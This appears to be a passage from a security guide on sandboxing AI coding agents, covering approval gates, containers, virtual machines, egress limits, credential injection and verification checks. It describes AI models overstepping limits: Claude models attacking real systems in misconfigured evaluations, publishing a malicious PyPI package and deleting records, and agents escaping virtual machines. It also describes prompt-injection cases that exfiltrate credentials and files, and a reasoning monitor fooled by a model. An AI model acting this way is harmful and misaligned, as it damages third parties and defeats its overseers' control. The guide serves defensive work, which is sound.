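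| Test | Without a gate | With ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, ten models | 62 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Harmless tasks completed, ten models | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

ShellPlan also rejected all 4,174 prepared attack commands. Smaller models accounted for most of the lost tasks, and six leading models completed all 36 standard development tasks.

Despite its scores, ShellPlan's guarantees hold only for programs that someone has specified correctly, on a machine whose other software and settings are trustworthy. Li also leaves out of scope the use of an authorised command to read files outside the project, which is where the cloud credentials are on the laptop. ShellPlan could therefore protect files very well from unwanted changes, but the developer would still need something else to keep the credentials secret.

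The most radical proposal is to replace the model's shell with typed tools, which accept requests with fixed fields such as a file path and the new text. A request to delete a file then has only one meaning, which removes the disagreement over parsing and most of the difficulty that Rice's theorem describes.

The problem returns when an agent can combine tools. An agent that has one tool to edit files and another to run the tests can write any program and execute it, and both requests look harmless. Anderson's panel thought that a database query system could be made reasonably secure even on the machines of 1972, provided that users could only run its queries and not do general programming. An agent that answers customers' questions about their orders can work within that limit, but a coding agent can't, because its user wants it to do general programming.

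### When a gate does become a boundary

By the same analysis, a gate can be a security boundary if it runs outside the agent, sits at the resource it protects, and accepts only a closed set of typed requests.

The developer could move the cloud credentials from the laptop to a small service on another machine and delete every copy the agent can reach. The service would accept only three requests from the agent: read a log, list the servers, and restart the test server. If a planted sentence led the agent to try to delete the production database, the service would not accept the request, and the agent would have no credentials to delete the database directly.

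This service passes all of Anderson's tests. The agent cannot tamper with it, because it runs on another machine under another account. Every request to the cloud account goes through it, because there is no other route. It accepts only three requests and rejects everything else. Three are few enough to analyse completely, and Rice's theorem does not apply because none of them is a program. Saltzer and Schroeder called an arrangement like this a protected subsystem, in which only the subsystem's own programs can touch the data and everyone else has to use its designated entry points. NVIDIA now likewise demands that the system performing an agent's action also check it.

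All three conditions matter. If the service ran on another machine but accepted arbitrary shell commands, the agent couldn't tamper with the service, but the service still couldn't reliably predict what a command would do. If the service accepted only the three requests but a copy of the credentials stayed in the developer's home folder, the agent could use that copy to bypass the service.

Such a gate can include a person. If restarting the server requires the developer's approval, that approval covers only that request, and the service can block the restart without it. But the service cannot determine whether a permitted request is wise. A compromised agent could still restart the test server at a disruptive time or read a log containing private information. The boundary limits the agent to the three requests, so the developer has to choose requests whose misuse is tolerable.

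### Is a bypass a vulnerability?

If a gate in the harness is not a boundary, getting past it doesn't seem to be a vulnerability. Nous Research now takes this position for Hermes. In an April 2026 version of its security policy, however, it called the approval system "a core security boundary" and treated prompt injection as out of scope unless it led to a concrete bypass of that system. The later policy puts bypasses of the gate's patterns out of scope. The user guide's description of command approval as a security boundary may be left over from the earlier position.

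Outsiders have still filed reports. A software flaw can receive a number in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities, without the maker's agreement. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, has one such entry, CVE-2026-9350, for the code of the Hermes approval gate. VulDB, a vulnerability database that can assign CVE numbers, published it in May 2026 with a severity of 7.3 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale. The affected releases date from April, when the policy still called the gate a boundary, so there is a strong case that the report was in scope under the policy at that time.

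Another entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2509* (2026), concerns a flaw in Skills Guard, a scanner that looks for planted instructions in add-on skills. It lists the flaw as a vulnerability, also scored 7.3, although the current policy says that this scanner is not a boundary either. Both entries record that Nous Research did not respond to the reporter, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-9353* (2026), which covers the same scanner flaw, lists version 0.15.0 as fixing it. That fits the policy, under which such fixes are welcome as ordinary improvements.

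Advisories for bypassed approval checks are common. Li counted 171 between July 2025 and October 2026, using identifiers from the CVE catalogue and GitHub's advisory database. Ten mainstream agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, account for 58, and the open-source agent OpenClaw accounts for the other 113. Claude Code is on the list despite Anthropic's disclaimer about its command rules. These counts are a poor guide to which agent is safest, because they also depend on how many people are looking for flaws and whether the maker issues advisories.

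Microsoft has faced the same question with Windows for years and has a more detailed answer. In its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, Microsoft asks whether a flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to warrant a fix. According to Threatpost, Microsoft defines a security boundary as separating code and data that have different levels of trust. Boundaries include the kernel and the virtual machine, while disk encryption and the Windows Hello login are security features. Microsoft treats defence-in-depth features separately because they may have limitations by design.

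An approval gate in the harness fits best in that last group, which supports Nous Research's position. Treating every gap in a denylist as a vulnerability would also be impractical. A denylist will always have gaps, so the maintainers would issue advisories indefinitely, and each fix would suggest to users that the list was now complete.

Under Microsoft's scheme, however, some Windows security features that are not boundaries still qualify for security updates, so a flaw in an approval gate may warrant an advisory even if the gate is not a boundary. The word "bypass" covers two kinds of flaw. One is a command that no pattern matches, which is a limit of the method. The other is a programming error that stops the gate from being consulted or makes it ignore its own rules, which is an ordinary defect that the maintainers can fix permanently. The GCVE entry for the Hermes gate is classified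 under "missing authorization" and "incorrect authorization", which suggests the second kind. Users who rely on the gate to catch accidents need to know about such a defect, and an advisory is the usual way to tell them.

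## Choosing an operating-system sandbox, container or virtual machine

An operating system can confine an agent without predicting what its commands will do. To open a file, start another program or send network traffic, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and the kernel can allow or refuse each one. The kernel can therefore stop the laptop agent's test files from opening the cloud credentials, whatever code those files contain. Rewording the command that runs them makes no difference, because the kernel checks the system calls rather than the text of the command.

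According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the main reason to enforce limits at the operating-system level is that they also cover the programs a command starts, which the harness can't see or control.

A sandbox therefore does much better than a gate on Anderson's tests for a reference monitor. The agent's programs can't rewrite the kernel's rules or access a file without going through the kernel. But Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, so nobody can analyse it completely, and a flaw anywhere in it may let a program escape the sandbox. The options differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's programs can reach.

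### What each option shares with the host

A process sandbox runs commands directly on the laptop under extra restrictions. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt. *Sandbox & Security* lists several Linux mechanisms for Codex. Landlock restricts the paths a process can use, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Bubblewrap uses a kernel feature called namespaces to give a group of processes its own view of the filesystem.

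Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex combined Landlock and seccomp on Linux. Commands run by Codex could write only to folders the user had approved, and by default had no outgoing network access.

A container uses namespaces more broadly than a process sandbox does. The programs inside have their own process list and network, and they see only the files in the container's image and any folders the operator mounts (makes visible inside the container). But a container still shares the host's kernel, as a process sandbox does.

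gVisor reduces that exposure. It intercepts a container's system calls and handles most of them in a program of its own, so malicious code has to break gVisor first and then has only limited access to the real kernel. A virtual machine goes further and runs a separate kernel, called the guest kernel, on hardware that the processor and the hypervisor simulate.

| Option | Shared with the host | What a kernel flaw would expose | Start-up and upkeep | Suits |
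|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel | The whole laptop | Almost no delay; one or two packages on Linux | Everyday work with a developer present |
| Container | The kernel | The whole laptop | Short start; an image and a list of mounts to maintain | Unattended work, teams, automated builds |
| gVisor | The kernel, behind gVisor's substitute | The whole laptop, but only after a break in gVisor | Slow file access; some setup | Untrusted content, many customers on one server |
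| Virtual machine | Hardware and hypervisor | The guest only, unless the hypervisor also has a flaw | A boot, reserved memory and a second operating system to update | Hostile content, or a policy that requires a separate kernel |

According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, gVisor adds almost no overhead to pure calculation, but it makes simple system calls about twice as slow, and programs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Coding agents open and close many files when they install a project's dependencies, for instance. At those rates, 30 seconds of such work would take at least five minutes.

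Virtual machines vary widely in the resources they use. Firecracker, which leaves out most simulated devices, can boot one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. The desktop virtual machine that Anthropic built for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, is much heavier. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* reports a 10 GB disk image, four processor cores and 4 GB of memory.

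NVIDIA and Anthropic disagree somewhat about whether a separate kernel is worthwhile. NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation because agents run arbitrary code by design, and that code can attack a shared kernel directly. It considers gVisor an intermediate measure whose guarantees may be weaker. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when correctly set up, but warns that a virtual machine is only as secure as its hypervisor and simulated devices. Both companies consider an ordinary container weaker than gVisor or a virtual machine.

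A developer who watches the agent and gives it only trusted material could start with a process sandbox. The laptop agent reads strangers' READMEs and runs on the same machine as credentials for a production cloud account, so a container around the whole agent is a better minimum. A virtual machine is better still if the laptop has memory to spare. On a Mac, the gap between containers and virtual machines is smaller than the one shown in the table, because Docker, the most common container software, runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine. But Docker usually shares the user's home folder with that virtual machine, so someone who broke out of the container might still reach the developer's files.

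### Matching the sandbox to its users

Anthropic uses three containment patterns for its own products and chooses among them based partly on what the users can judge. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. The user's computer is never at risk, but Claude can't work on the files there. With this pattern, Anthropic mainly wants to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers isolated from each other.

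Claude Code has to work on the developer's machine. Anthropic launched it with approval prompts for writes, shell commands and network access, reasoning that developers can read a shell command and judge the risk. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the prompts, so Anthropic added the process sandbox.

Most Cowork users can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic contained the agent in a way that didn't depend on their approval decisions. It ran the agent in a virtual machine that could access only the folder the user selected and Claude's own configuration folder.

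Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Prompts fell because Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without asking for approval, since the sandbox limits the damage they can do. Claude Code also has a mode that keeps the usual prompts for sandboxed commands, but this loses most of the reduction.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) first reported the figure, attributing it to internal use. Anthropic's staff may not be typical, and a project that needs many outside services would probably see a smaller fall. The figure measures interruptions rather than harm, but it is good evidence that a sandbox can make an agent more convenient to use. This matters because people tend to switch off inconvenient controls.

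### Shell commands or the whole agent

An operator also has to decide how much of the agent to confine. Nous Research supports two arrangements for Hermes. In terminal-backend isolation, the agent runs on the host and sends its shell commands to a container, a cloud sandbox or another machine. In whole-process wrapping, everything runs inside the sandbox, including the harness.

| Route | Terminal-backend isolation | Whole-process wrapping |
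|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Confined | Confined |
| File tools | Confined | Confined |
| Tool that executes Python scripts | On the host | Confined |
| Local MCP servers | On the host | Confined |
| Plugins, hooks and skills | On the host | Confined |

Terminal-backend isolation protects adequately against destructive shell commands and unwanted file edits. It does not contain a compromised agent, which could still use the Python tool on the host. For agents that read content the operator doesn't control, Nous Research therefore supports only whole-process wrapping. The operator can do this with Hermes's own Docker image or by running Hermes inside NVIDIA's OpenShell.

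Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers even less than Hermes's terminal backend. The file tools, hooks and local MCP servers all run outside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. To confine them too, a developer can run Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime applies the built-in sandbox's Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions to the whole process.

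Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of project files that could run code in Claude Code before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code was loading the project's settings, including its hooks, too early, and Anthropic fixed this by delaying the load until the developer agrees. A sandbox around the whole process would have limited what such a hook could reach, while a sandbox around only the shell commands does not restrict hooks that run outside it.

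Sandboxing the whole agent creates another problem, because its configuration is inside the sandbox too. Claude Code needs to write to its settings folder to work, so a compromised session could add a hook or an MCP server there, which would run unconfined the next time the developer started Claude Code outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises blocking writes to the files from which Claude Code loads its configuration. A developer can also use both layers, with a container around the agent and the built-in sandbox around its commands.

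### What Cowork moved out of its virtual machine

Cowork moved from one arrangement towards the other. At first, its whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic points out that this had an advantage over Claude Code, because no outside process could exempt a command from confinement. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides which commands to confine, and a planted instruction or a careless approval might get it to make an exception.

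But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved the local MCP servers out, because they were hard to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine updated, and some needed access to host programs such as databases.

Anthropic describes the security impact of moving the loop as minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. That is fair for shell commands, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, file reads and writes, web fetches and local plugin servers also run directly on the device in these sessions, under the application's permission system. If an error in that system allows access to the wrong path, the hypervisor no longer limits the damage. File tools take typed requests,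 which are fairly easy to check, but a local MCP server is an ordinary program, so Anthropic lets administrators disable such servers on managed computers.

In return, Cowork's file and web tools now keep working when the virtual machine fails, and only shell commands and code fail, with an error that the workspace is unavailable. New sessions avoid the trade-off because Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, with the agent loop and the code together in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. On individual paid plans, only tasks that began on the device before October 6, 2026 still run locally.

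### Which files the agent can read and change

For the laptop agent in a container, the most useful setting is a short list of mounts. The developer mounts the project folder and nothing else from the home folder, so the cloud credentials and login keys aren't in the container. Projects often contain secrets too, typically in files named `.env`, so the developer should leave those files out or give the agent a copy of the project without them.

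Claude Code's process sandbox needs more configuration, because by default its commands can write only to the project and a few other folders but can read almost the whole computer. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* notes that this includes the folders that hold cloud credentials and login keys. The settings below, in the project's own settings file, close that gap for shell commands:

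```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The last two entries hide the home folder and make the project readable again. `failIfUnavailable` stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't start, since it would otherwise run commands without one. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents Claude from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. Some language tools install themselves in the home folder, so the developer would have to allow those paths too. The read limits don't apply to Claude Code's own Read tool, which needs a separate permission rule.

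NVIDIA considers it mandatory to limit network access and block writes outside the project. It only recommends blocking reads, presumably because the network limits should keep stolen secrets from leaving. On a laptop with production credentials, blocking reads is as important as blocking writes, because the network limits may have a gap.

#### Read-only, writable or something between

If the agent only had to explain why the tests fail, the developer could mount the project read-only. But this agent also has to clear away old files, so it needs write access. An overlay filesystem is a good compromise because it records the agent's changes in a separate layer, which the developer can inspect before applying or discarding them. Cowork has another compromise, a mode that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. That would prevent the worst result of a misunderstood clean-up,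 though the agent could still destroy a file by overwriting it.

Nous Research describes an optional undo feature in Hermes that takes snapshots of the project, called checkpoints, before file edits and destructive commands. The developer can preview a checkpoint and restore the whole project or a single file from it. Checkpoints are stored in the developer's home folder, so an unconfined agent could delete them along with the project. They help after an accident but don't replace a backup that the agent can't reach.

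#### Links

A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another path. A link inside the project could point to a file elsewhere in the home folder, and a program that checked only the link's own path would treat that file as part of the project. Anthropic warns, based on its work on Cowork's mounts, that the program has to resolve the link first and then check the resulting path.

The risk is greatest where an application checks paths itself, as Cowork's file tools now do. Seatbelt checks the resolved path. In a container, a link to an unmounted folder can't reach that folder, because the kernel looks for the link's target among the container's own files.

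#### Files that run later, outside the sandbox

Trusted programs outside the sandbox may still run what the agent writes to the project folder. Git runs scripts called hooks from the project's `.git` folder, and code editors read their settings from the project. The agent's own settings can name programs to start.

Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from writing to many of these files, even inside a folder they can otherwise write to. The protected files include Git's hooks and configuration, the settings of two popular code editors, shell start-up files and Claude Code's own settings. A user can't exempt one of these paths without turning off filesystem isolation altogether. NVIDIA likewise says that only the user should change the agent's configuration files, by hand, and that the agent shouldn't be able to change them even with the user's approval.

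Other tools can also protect specific files and folders inside a writable project. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes the project writable but blocks access to `.env` files and keeps the folder that defines the development container read-only. In Docker, a developer can mount `.git/hooks` read-only on top of the writable project.

A sandbox may not protect files created during a session. On macOS, Anthropic's sandbox runtime checks its built-in list of protected paths whenever a program writes, so it also covers repositories the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime builds the list once, at launch, and misses anything created later. Anthropic recommends reviewing the writable folders after an unattended run.

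A list of files the agent may not edit cannot protect the tests and build scripts, because editing them is the agent's job. The developer should run them inside the sandbox too, at least until someone has read the changes.

### Hermes's container, flag by flag

Hermes starts every Docker container with a fixed set of options, which Nous Research publishes with short comments. Several of these options concern Linux capabilities, which divide the powers of root, the administrator account, into separate permissions.

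| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Removes every capability, so root inside the container starts with none of root's special powers |
| `--cap-add DAC_OVERRIDE` | Lets root write to mounted folders whatever their file permissions |
| `--cap-add CHOWN` | Lets package managers change who owns a file |
| `--cap-add FOWNER` | Lets package managers change the permissions of files that belong to other users |
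| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | Stops a process from gaining powers by starting a program that normally runs with its owner's rights |
| `--pids-limit 256` | Caps the number of processes, so a runaway program can't exhaust the laptop |
| `--tmpfs /tmp:rw,nosuid,size=512m` | Keeps temporary files in memory, up to 512 MB, and ignores any special rights set on programs there |
| `--tmpfs /var/tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=256m` | Does the same for a second temporary folder, up to 256 MB, and stops programs from running directly from it |

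Hermes adds two more capabilities when a container starts as root and has to switch to a less powerful user. The published configuration gives a container one processor core, 5 GB of memory and 50 GB of disk, though the disk limit works only with certain storage setups.

These settings are sensible, but Anthropic's example of a hardened container is stricter. It makes the container's own filesystem read-only, runs the agent as an ordinary user and removes the network connection. Hermes's base options do none of these. The first two would interfere with package managers, so leaving them out lets an agent install software but removes some protection. Network access needs its own limits, whatever the container's other settings.

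The operator also chooses how long the files last. In persistent mode, Hermes keeps the container's workspace and root's home folder on the host and reuses them in later sessions, so a planted file or a leftover secret can survive into the next task. In ephemeral mode, the workspace is in memory and disappears at clean-up. NVIDIA recommends disposable sandboxes or regular rebuilding, for example every week for a virtual machine. Ephemeral mode is a better default for an agent that reads strangers' pages, if the developer saves the work before clean-up.

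### What a sandbox breaks

Developers tend to notice a sandbox when something stops working. Anthropic has a long list of such cases for Claude Code:

- Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox.
- Most database drivers can't connect, even to a permitted host, because they ignore the sandbox's network proxy.
- On macOS, Git can't fetch or push over SSH, and some command-line tools for cloud services can fail to verify secure connections.
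- The test runner Jest may hang unless the developer turns off its file watcher.

Apache Magpie documents another case, in which a hardware security key works outside its sandbox but appears to be missing inside, because the sandbox blocks the socket that programs use to reach the key.

When a command doesn't work inside the sandbox, developers usually make an exception for it, which can weaken the sandbox more than they intend. A command on Claude Code's exclusion list runs with the developer's full access. If that command runs a script from the project, the agent can edit the script first. Excluding all Docker commands is especially risky, because anyone who can control Docker on the host can effectively control the host.

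A narrower fix is often available, such as allowing one more folder or one more host. If the agent needs Docker, a virtual machine may be better. Docker Sandboxes gives an agent a small virtual machine with its own copy of the Docker service, so the agent can build and run containers without using the laptop's Docker service.

Running an agent in a virtual machine or the cloud also makes security monitoring harder for organisations. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. This software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so all the agent's commands appear as a single hypervisor process. It doesn't cover cloud sessions either, because they don't run on the company's computers. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs but acknowledges that retrieving logs afterwards is not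 live monitoring.

The isolation that keeps a compromised agent away from the laptop also hides the agent's activity from the security team. A company that has to monitor every endpoint should decide how to handle this before it deploys the agent. A security team that discovers the gap later may ban the sandbox, which would leave the laptops less safe.

### Checks to run from inside

A sandbox can be switched on without enforcing its limits. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a flaw, since fixed, that left network limits unenforced when the configuration allowed no domains, the strictest setting. A user reading the configuration would not have noticed the flaw, but could have found it by trying to connect to the network from inside the sandbox.

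The auditor should ask the agent to run each test, so that the test runs the same way as the agent's real commands. In Claude Code, a command that the user types at the shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so it doesn't test the sandbox. If Claude offers to retry a failed test without the sandbox, the auditor should decline.

The checks below suit the laptop agent. The first three work on macOS and Linux, and the others need Linux, which can be in a container on a Mac. Several come from *Verification checks*, a list of 18 pass-or-fail tests for claude-sandbox, which runs Claude Code inside bubblewrap.

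| Test | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| `wc -c < ~/.aws/credentials` | An error, or a size of 0 |
| `touch ~/sandbox-probe` | An error, or a file that exists only inside the container |
| `touch .git/hooks/probe` | An error, although the rest of the project is writable |
| `ls /var/run/docker.sock` | No such file |
| `ls /run/user /run/secrets` | Empty or missing folders |
| `cat /proc/self/status` | `NoNewPrivs` is 1, and `CapEff` is all zeros |
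| `cat /sys/fs/cgroup/pids.max` | The process limit, which is 256 for Hermes |

The first test prints the size of the credentials file rather than its contents, so the secret stays out of the model's context if the sandbox fails. `CapEff` encodes the capabilities a process holds. For root in a Hermes container, it should end in `b`, which stands for the three capabilities that Hermes adds back, or in `cb` if Hermes has also added the two for switching users. The last test only reads the process limit, because trying to exceed it could freeze the laptop if the limit were missing.

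An error counts as a pass only if the sandbox caused it. The auditor should first confirm that the reading and writing tests succeed in an ordinary terminal, then delete the probe files. Without this check, a missing credentials file could look like a working sandbox.

The auditor should then repeat the credentials test through every other route the agent has, such as its file-reading tool, Python tool and each local MCP server. With Hermes in terminal-backend isolation, the shell should be unable to reach the file, but a script in the Python tool may well reach it, because the script runs on the host. These tests take a few minutes, and the operator should repeat them after every update to the agent, the sandbox or the operating system.

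## Limiting network access, credentials and damage to remote systems

A sandbox protects the laptop, but the most valuable things the agent can reach are on other computers. A cloud provider's servers normally execute any request that has a valid credential, whether it came from the developer's terminal or from a locked-down container. If the developer puts the cloud credentials in the container so that the agent can read server logs, the agent can also delete the production database, and the laptop's kernel won't stop it.

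To steal a secret, an agent must be able to read it and send it out. To damage a remote system, it needs a route to that system and a credential the system accepts. In each case, removing either condition is enough in principle, but any single limit may have a gap, so the developer should restrict both. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* adds that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out login keys, and without file limits, it could alter the system to regain network access.

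### A theft that the user asked for

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, Claude Code had access to cloud credentials and a network route for sending them out. An employee pasted in a prompt that led it to do so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same instructions.

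All 25 runs used one prompt, so the result is a poor guide to how often such attacks work in general. But the limits that would have stopped this one don't depend on what the model decides:

| Limit | Effect in the exercise |
|---|---|
| Block reads of the credentials folder | Claude has nothing to send |
| Deny outbound traffic by default | The request to the outside address fails |
| Keep the credentials outside the sandbox | There is no file to read |
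| Use short-lived tokens | The theft succeeds, but the token soon expires |
| Give each token a narrow scope | The theft succeeds, but the thief can do less with the token |

Anthropic considers limits on the environment, such as the first two, the only defence that works in this situation. Asking the employee for approval would have been a weak substitute, because they had already agreed to run the prompt for a colleague.

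The prompt was still a hazard after the exercise because the researchers shared it on the company's Slack, which some internal agents read. When someone pointed this out, the team added a marker string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Denying outbound traffic by default

NVIDIA lists egress control first among its mandatory measures. Restricting outbound connections prevents data theft and also makes the machine harder for an attacker to control remotely, since remote control usually requires a program inside the sandbox to connect to the attacker.

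The strictest limit is no network access at all, which Docker provides with `--network none`. The laptop agent could run many of its tests this way once someone has installed the project's dependencies. But if the whole agent runs in the container, the harness still has to reach the model provider, so the developer has to allow at least one connection.

When the agent tries an address that isn't on the list, Claude Code asks the user by default. In the exercise, it would have asked the person who had just pasted in the attacker's instructions. An administrator can turn on `allowManagedDomainsOnly` to block unlisted domains without asking.

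*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network policy for the company's own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks some outright and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex's web searches use a cache that OpenAI maintains, so they don't contact live sites. NVIDIA also recommends company-wide blocks that no user can override, and a new approval for every connection to a destination that isn't on the allowed list. When an agent works while the developer is away, refusing unfamiliar connections is a better default than asking for approval.

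#### Tests that were online by mistake

In four incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude models attacked real systems from test environments that people assumed were cut off from the internet. A configuration error had connected the environments to it, although the prompts told the models that they had no internet access.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

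Anthropic judges that the models behaved recklessly and were biased in how they read evidence that the systems were real. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Monitors and classifiers had mixed results when Anthropic later tested them on the incidents. New live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic has studied in depth, and the classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A closed network would have stopped that attack whether or not the model thought the environment was real.

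Anthropic also took a long time to find the errors. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the cases on 30 July. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed a set of transcripts. An alarm on unexpected outbound connections might have exposed the problem during the first run.

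An operator should therefore test the network limit before telling an agent that it is offline. If the statement is false, the agent may treat a real system as part of an exercise. GitLab warns of a similar problem in its own agent platform, where a job runs without the network policy by default if the sandbox can't start. The only sign is a warning in the log. Since version 19.6, administrators have been able to make such jobs fail instead.

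#### OpenAI's offline training

Since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI has isolated its models more strictly. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains its frontier models with no live internet access, puts sandboxes inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

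Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the testing agents escaped from the virtual machines through flaws that OpenAI says it has since disclosed and fixed. The models in training use a stored copy of web material instead of live sites.

After the July attack, OpenAI kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication. The testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the restrictions. Operators listing an agent's routes to the internet should include supporting services like these, which are easy to forget.

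OpenAI can also now stop a model quickly, which it could not do in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* describes how a system in training got online and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot. A reviewer acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

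OpenAI's *Control Room* introduces the system that now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each research job gets an ID from Control Room.
2. The job sends this ID with every request for model output.
3. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system tells Control Room to mark the ID as terminated, and later requests fail.

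The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that handles the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, every request fails too. OpenAI put the check where the model runs because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs.

A developer with one laptop doesn't need this apparatus; OpenAI's models in training, unlike the models it releases, may also not have finished their safety training. But the developer should still have a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent's own program. The developer can stop the container from outside, or revoke the agent's tokens at the services that issued them, which works even if a copy of a token has left the laptop.

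### Sending exceptions through a proxy

A proxy is a program that makes network connections on behalf of others. In Claude Code's sandbox, it runs outside the sandbox and handles all the traffic from sandboxed commands:

1. A program in the sandbox asks the proxy for a connection to a named host, such as `github.com`.
2. The proxy compares the name with the list of allowed domains.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy opens the connection and passes data both ways.
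4. If it isn't, the proxy refuses, or Claude Code asks the user.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so this kind of proxy checks the host's name but can't read what the program sends there. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list, because the proxy relies on the name the program supplies. A stricter proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again, which requires the operator to make the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy then handles every password and token in readable form, so it becomes a target and needs its own protection.

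Looking up a host's address also sends data out of the sandbox. NVIDIA therefore recommends restricting these lookups to designated servers.

#### An allowed domain allows everything on it

Anthropic learned about the limits of domain lists from an outside researcher's report on Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service, `api.anthropic.com`, so that domain was on its list. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. Every part of the sandbox worked as designed, and the proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the list.

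Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which intercepts traffic to the service and passes only requests that carry the session's own token. Anthropic put the proxy there because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But a program that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

Anthropic now describes an entry on the list as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function that anyone can reach through the domain. The laptop agent's likely exceptions all grant more than the developer intends:

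| Allowed domain | What the developer wants | What else it permits | A narrower grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model provider | Queries to the model | File uploads to any customer's account | Only requests with the session's own token |
| A package registry | Downloads | Publishing packages | A read-only mirror |
| GitHub | Work on one project | Writing to any repository for which the agent has a token, including an attacker's | Only requests for that project, with the developer's token |
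| The cloud provider | Reading logs | Everything the credentials allow, and uploads to other customers' storage | A service that accepts a few fixed requests |

The package registry is a risk, as Mythos 5 showed when it published on PyPI. Services inside a company need the same scrutiny. GitLab notes that if an agent takes over an allowed service, it can use that service's connections, so it could reach the internet through a logging server that has internet access.

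Narrower grants usually need a proxy that inspects traffic. Hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable across Anthropic's products, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. An operator should therefore use an established proxy where one exists and spend most of the testing time on any custom rules.

### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

An agent can often use a credential without being able to read it, through a method called credential injection. Say the agent needs to fetch code from a private repository:

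1. The developer gives the token to a proxy outside the sandbox.
2. The agent sends its request without a token.
3. The proxy checks that the request is one the developer permits.
4. The proxy adds the token and forwards the request to GitHub.

If an attacker takes over the agent, there is no token in the sandbox to steal. Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced powers for that session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's own access.

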